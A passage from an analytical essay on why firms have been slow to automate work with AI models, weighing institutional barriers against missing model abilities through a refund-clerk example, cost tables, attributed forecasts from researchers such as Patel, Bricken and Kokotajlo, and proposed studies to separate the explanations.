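Patel's essay also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, on why skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants can join an economy immediately when new technologies take decades. Byrnes says the immigrants work out for themselves where they can be useful, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do so too.

A comment below *Big tech transitions are slow* makes the same argument more cautiously, saying that such a person takes years, months or even weeks to fit in. Another commenter doubts that most immigrants fit in within weeks. A senior banker might move abroad and soon run an important desk at JPMorgan, but very few immigrants are in that position, and many start with odd jobs. Even a highly skilled surgeon may have to wait for a licence after moving abroad.

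New employees bring several things with them, and only some are abilities.

| What a new refund clerk has | Ability or institution? | Could a better model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sense to notice a missing fact and ask about it | Ability | Yes |
| Colleagues who will answer | Institution | No |
| Skill that grows with practice | Ability | Yes |
| Legal standing to sign a contract or hold a licence | Institution | No |
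| A job and a reputation to lose | Institution | No |
| A manager, a login and a first week of training | Institution | No |

Getting information from people depends partly on an agent's ability and partly on the organization it works in. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often guessed when they should have asked, which is a weakness in the models. But even an agent that always asked wouldn't get an answer if it couldn't message the warehouse, or if the staff there ignored it.

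The institutions matter much more in some jobs than others. The retailer already pays for its clerks' mistakes and could pay for a model's too, and it can give an agent a login. An agent doing a doctor's job would need a medical licence, which a hospital can't give it. Missing institutions are therefore a good explanation for slow change in medicine, but a poor one for why a small podcast company still hires people to choose clips.

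The comparison also concerns AGI, which Byrnes (2025) says does not exist yet. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re* defines it as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. If he is right, today's models lack some ability that people have. Adoption can still matter, because a tool far less capable than an employee can take years to use well. Firms got more out of spreadsheets, for example, as they learned to use them.

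### If progress stopped today

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that even if AI progress stalled completely, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because the work is so valuable and data on it is fairly easy to collect. He said automating it would be worthwhile even if people had to feed each task to the model by hand.

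His colleague Sholto Douglas clarified that they meant a halt only in algorithms, the methods for building and training models. Companies would still collect data and train models on it, so the models would keep improving at particular jobs. This is a much weaker halt than one that leaves everybody using today's models unchanged.

Patel disagreed in his June essay, predicting that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, and that more data would make little difference unless models could also learn on the job. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about jobs, so their predictions don't directly contradict each other. If a model took over half the tasks in every clerk's job, the retailer would still need clerks for the other half.

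Much of the disagreement depends on how many firms do a task in the same way. Suppose collecting data and training a model for one small task costs $50,000, and the task takes $2,000 of staff time a year at each firm. A single firm would need 25 years to recover the cost. If 1,000 firms could use the same model, they would save $2 million a year between them and recover the cost in about nine days. Bricken and Douglas have tasks shared by many firms in mind, while Patel's macrophages are an example of a task specific to one. Refund decisions are probably closer to the shared case, since retailers have similar policies and can put the differences in a prompt.

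If nobody could train models any further and firms could only improve the software and procedures around them, some obstacles to using models would shrink much more than others.

| Obstacle | What years of work around a fixed model could do | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems with no connections | Engineers and coding agents could build most of them | Systems that belong to other companies |
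| Rules that nobody wrote down | Staff could write many of them down | Decisions that depend on taste or judgement |
| Too few test cases | Firms could build large evaluation sets | Work on which experts disagree |
| Errors in single decisions | Second checks and better sorting of hard cases would catch many | Mistakes that the model makes every time and no check catches |
| Errors over long tasks | Engineers could split tasks into short, checked steps | Tasks that nobody can split or check |
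| Prompt injection | Firms could limit the damage from an attack | The weakness itself |
| Permissions, liability and audits | Firms, courts and lawmakers could settle many of the open questions | Uses that the law reserves for people |
| No learning on the job | Programs could store notes and past decisions | Skill that people can't put into words |

In the refund example, replacing the person who checks decisions with a second model raises the retailer's gain from $2.10 to $3.86 a request, if the two models' errors are independent. A perfect model would raise it to $5.90, so better engineering would achieve almost half of the possible improvement without a better model.

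A halt in model progress would make some of this work easier. Providers would have less reason to retire old models, so prompts and tests would stay usable for longer. Firms would also lose their main reason to wait for next year's model. But they couldn't rely on a better model to fix a component that almost works, so some would abandon projects they now keep going.

The claim that models have changed existing computer systems little can mean at least three things.

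- **Little has changed so far.** Surveys up to early 2026 support this for most firms, with programming as the clearest exception.
- **Little would change after a halt.** This requires the models to lack abilities that firms can't work around.
- **Much would change after a halt, but slowly.** This requires most of the remaining obstacles to yield to engineering and reorganisation.

Evidence for the first claim fits the third just as well as the second, though people often use it to support the second. Patel's prediction doesn't support the second claim either, because a loss of 20% of white-collar jobs would be below his limit and still be an enormous change.

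Judging by the table, the third reading seems right for frequent tasks with clear rules and recoverable mistakes, such as refunds. The second is more plausible for jobs that depend on months of experience. It is also right about many core systems, but for a different reason. A bank's ledger has to add up exactly every time, and ordinary code already ensures this at almost no cost. The bank would have little reason to replace that code with calls to a model, even a much better one, though such a model might help rewrite the code.

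All of this assumes the halt happens now. Patel and Bricken made their predictions when the longest time horizons were about a tenth of what they are today, so a halt in December 2026 would leave firms with much more capable models than either had in mind.

### Will the missing abilities stay missing?

Patel has since become much more optimistic about progress. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

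Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He expects similar progress in AI research because its results are also easy to check.

Eleven days later, Patel (2026) had not changed his mind about today's models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he wrote that they are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". "Almost everything" seems too strong if he means separate tasks, because models now do many of these as well as skilled people. It is more defensible if he means whole jobs, the standard he usually uses to judge models.

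Patel has changed his view of how people will solve the learning problem. In December 2025 he thought it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. He now expects narrow skill at AI research to produce more general models, and to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* forecast, had made a similar argument in reply to the June essay. At the time, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo put the date at the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up its own development first.

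Others expect this to take longer. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, models could gain the missing abilities before most firms finish adopting the current ones.

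Critics challenge the normal-technology thesis on this point. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the thesis implies that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because models need to learn from real use. Believers in faster progress reply that companies can develop some abilities, such as programming, in the lab, and that these abilities may carry over to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself, though they think AI developers are nowhere near that.

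*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts wouldn't show that AI is like past technologies, because its effects may well be gradual at first but could still speed up later. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is a strange word for AI if Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could replace people in much of their work over a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but that it wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against.

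Some critics think the comparison with electricity is wrong even today. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) points out that language models, unlike electricity in factories, go straight to individuals and already have 800 million to a billion weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access isn't the same as diffusion, which depends on how long people use AI and what they use it for. Their figure for thinking models is a good example of how poorly user counts measure diffusion.

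Commenters on *Big tech transitions are slow* raise the more serious objection that a capable agent could do much of the engineering needed for its own adoption. One commenter also distinguishes technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them. This commenter had been asking artists about decorative capital letters for a website, and stopped the night image models became good enough. The switch didn't require any artist to learn a new tool or change a workflow.

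Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits come from deployment rather than invention, a thesis they call "almost tautological" and one that is hard to dispute. They also argue that better models won't overcome the barriers to diffusion, but this is true of only some barriers. A better model doesn't give an agent the right to read another company's records. But it can operate an old program that has no API through its screen, and if it makes few enough errors, the retailer can stop reviewing refunds.

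### Observations that would separate the explanations

If slow adoption is the main cause, new firms should gain much more from the same models than old firms that do the same work, because new firms have no old software or procedures to replace and few people who have to approve a purchase. If missing ability is the main cause, both kinds of firm should run into the same limits.

The evidence is mixed. The start-ups Amodei described adopt coding agents months before large firms, but he was describing adoption rather than value. Patel's business is closer to a real test because it is small, its owner is enthusiastic about AI, and it has no legal department to slow adoption. In February 2026 it still relied on people for work he had spent years trying to automate. This suggests missing ability, though only for one unusual firm. Patel also told Amodei that he couldn't see a "renaissance of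 software", with many new products that wouldn't otherwise exist, and asked why. Amodei replied that the effect would be very fast but not instant. If very small companies have released many more useful products since then, that would favour slow adoption as the explanation for the lag at older companies.

**Tasks with and without automatic checks.** Sutskever's account implies that models should be strongest where developers can score the results, and Amodei partly agrees. Amodei was almost certain that models would master programming, but had a little doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also said that skills were already carrying over from tasks that are easy to verify to those that are not. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions, even though it is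 starting to automate proofs.

Firms get more from AI in programming than in most other work, but this doesn't prove that the models lack ability elsewhere. Code can be checked automatically, which helps AI developers train models and also saves firms the cost of having people review the output. To separate these effects, researchers could give a model and a skilled person the same background material and ask experts to compare their work without knowing which was which. The firm's problem would be the cost of checking if the model's work was as good, and the model's lack of ability if it was clearly worse.

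Combining this comparison with the previous one would be even better. Suppose new firms cut the cost of programming by 40% and old firms cut it by 10%, while both cut the cost of video editing by 5%. Slow adoption would then explain most of the old firms' lag in programming, but missing ability would more likely explain why both kinds of firm saved so little on editing.

A firm could use one unchanged model for several years and record its net savings each quarter. If the savings kept rising, the cause must be better software and procedures around the model. If they levelled off after six months, the firm would probably have reached the model's limits or stopped trying to improve the software and procedures.

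There seems to be no published study of this kind. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approval about twice as often as new users, which is consistent with people learning to get more from a model. But people who found it unreliable may have stopped using it, and the research measured how much freedom users gave the agent rather than what they gained. Airbnb's assistant resolved a growing share of issues over about a year, but the models available to the company were improving too. Providers also tend to retire hosted models too soon for such a study, so the best candidates are firms that run a model on their own servers.
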